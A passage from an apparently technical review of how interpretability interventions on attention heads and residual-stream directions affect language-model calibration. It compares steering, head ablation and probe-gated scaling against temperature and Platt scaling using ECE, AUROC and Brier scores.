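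| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

Steering beats temperature scaling in three of the four rows because temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a rating by a number, which can move the rating towards 50% but never past it. If a model is right 20% of the time and always states 80%, a temperature of 2 lowers its stated confidence to 67% and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 53%, so its ECE stays above 0.30. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can reach 20%, and it beats both interventions in all four rows. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to outperform such corrections and present the interventions mainly as evidence about the circuit.

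The Brier scores suggest that the interventions mostly lower confidence on all answers. Llama's ECE of 0.302 after temperature scaling implies that it gets about 20% of PopQA right. Assigning 20% confidence to every answer would then give a Brier score of 0.16, and mean ablation gives 0.161. The nearly perfect ECE of 0.018 under mean ablation is therefore about what the model would get with the same low confidence on every answer.

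Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.146 and an ECE of 0.063. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 cut ECE to 0.020 but increased the Brier score to 0.161. The stronger intervention brought average confidence closer to accuracy but narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

### Intervening only on suspicious answers

Li and colleagues addressed this loss by weakening or strengthening heads only when the answer looked wrong. They had Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B solve maths problems and then answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they were confident. Qwen answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

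They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell confident wrong answers from confident right ones. In Qwen the probe reads layer 18 and controls the 128 heads of the next four layers. Each head's output $z$ becomes

$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g-1)\,s\bigr)\,z,$$

where $g$ is a learned scale for that head and $s$ is the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong, set to 0 if the estimate is below 0.5. A head with $g = 0$ and $s = 0.8$ therefore keeps 20% of its output, and every head is unchanged when the probe doesn't flag the answer. Training pushes the model towards "no" on wrong answers and penalises it for losing too much confidence on right ones.

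Intervening at the token just before the "yes" or "no" had these effects:

| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 21.9% to 11.7% | 26.3% to 16.9% |
| AUROC | 66.5% to 90.3% | 76.8% to 81.7% |
| Confident wrong answers switched to "no" | 82.2% | 52.5% |
| Confident right answers switched to "no" | 10.8% | 11.6% |

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. Temperature scaling preserves the order of these yes-or-no confidences, so it can't raise AUROC as Li and colleagues' intervention did. When they intervened on Qwen at the five preceding tokens instead, ECE fell to 9.2%, AUROC rose to 91.1%, and only 5.1% of confident right answers switched. Intervening at those tokens worked poorly on Gemma, where it corrected 9.5% of the confident wrong answers.

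The improvement doesn't show that the heads caused the overconfidence. The probe learned from labelled right and wrong answers, and its score may account for most of the gain in AUROC. A natural comparison would be to use that score directly as the model's confidence, but Li and colleagues compared their method only with adding a fixed direction to the activations. That alternative switched 0.1% of Qwen's confident wrong answers. The learned changes were also widespread, with 35 of the 128 scales moving by more than 0.5 from their starting value of 1 at the token before the rating.

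### Changing stated uncertainty in generated text

The clearest results on generated text come from directions in the residual stream, not from individual heads. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, prompted models to state high or low confidence on the same questions and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. They then added or subtracted this direction during generation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the direction subtracted at a strength of 0.75, and 86% with it added at the same strength.

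Such a shift alone only makes the model more or less confident about everything. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a different strength for each question. A probe first estimates from the activations how likely the model is to answer correctly, and steering then moves the stated confidence towards that estimate. On MATH, this reduced ECE substantially:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered for each question |
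|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

These results are for confidence averaged over 50 samples per question, not for a single reply. The model stated its confidence in a separate run, without solving the problem. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model solved the problem, stronger steering reduced its accuracy. As with the probe that Li and colleagues used, the information about correctness comes from a classifier trained on labelled answers, and steering only makes the model state it.

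Verbal hedging seems to work in a similar way. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues found that one linear feature governs how uncertain a model sounds, which correlates only moderately with how uncertain it actually is. They intervened on this feature to reduce hallucinations. *U-Space* (2026) describes directions for four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity. Steering along these directions, in the prompt or during written reasoning, makes the model express more uncertainty.

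These experiments change what the model writes, while the study of first-layer heads in GPT-2 Medium did not test for changes in the text. But a residual-stream direction can combine the outputs of many heads and MLPs. None of these studies counted hedging words such as "probably" before and after switching off particular heads, so they don't show that any head causes hedging in text.

### Self-repair and negative heads in these studies

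Ren and colleagues didn't check for self-repair. They measured calibration with the heads off and every other component free to change, but they didn't compare the heads' direct effects with the effect of removing them, or freeze later components or the final normalisation. Since CoCHI sets the heads' outputs to zero, part of the change in confidence could come from rescaling all the logits.

CoCHI also scores heads under different conditions from those in which it uses the scores. During training, hundreds of other gates may be partly or fully closed, while the final mask closes up to ten and leaves the rest open. A head that facilitates wrong answers during training may do something else under the final mask, as the unstable roles in the original method suggest.

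Zhao and colleagues' removal of the whole circuit comes closest to testing self-repair. If other components could fully take over, TSLD would have stayed high, but only 21–26% of it remained. That remainder could come from backup components or from routes that were active all along. When the top ten components in Qwen were removed one at a time, the individual drops in TSLD on PopQA added up to about 20.3, but removing all ten together lowered it by only 8.5. This smaller joint effect suggests that the same signal passes through several of the components in turn, so removing any one of them interrupts it. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, removing the two negative heads together had about five times the summed effect of removing each alone.

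None of these studies tested whether the components they weakened include negative heads. Ren and colleagues don't list the heads that CoCHI switched off, but their ranking gives some indication of whether negative heads were among them. In a multiple-choice prompt, a copy-suppression head could lower the score of the letter the model is about to choose. Gates trained to reproduce that choice would tend to close the head in both runs, so it would get on the list but rank near the bottom. A head that lowered the score of the correct letter would help produce a confident wrong answer, and CoCHI could switch it off. Computing each masked head's direct effect on the scores of the four letters would show whether CoCHI switched off such heads, and would take one forward pass per question.
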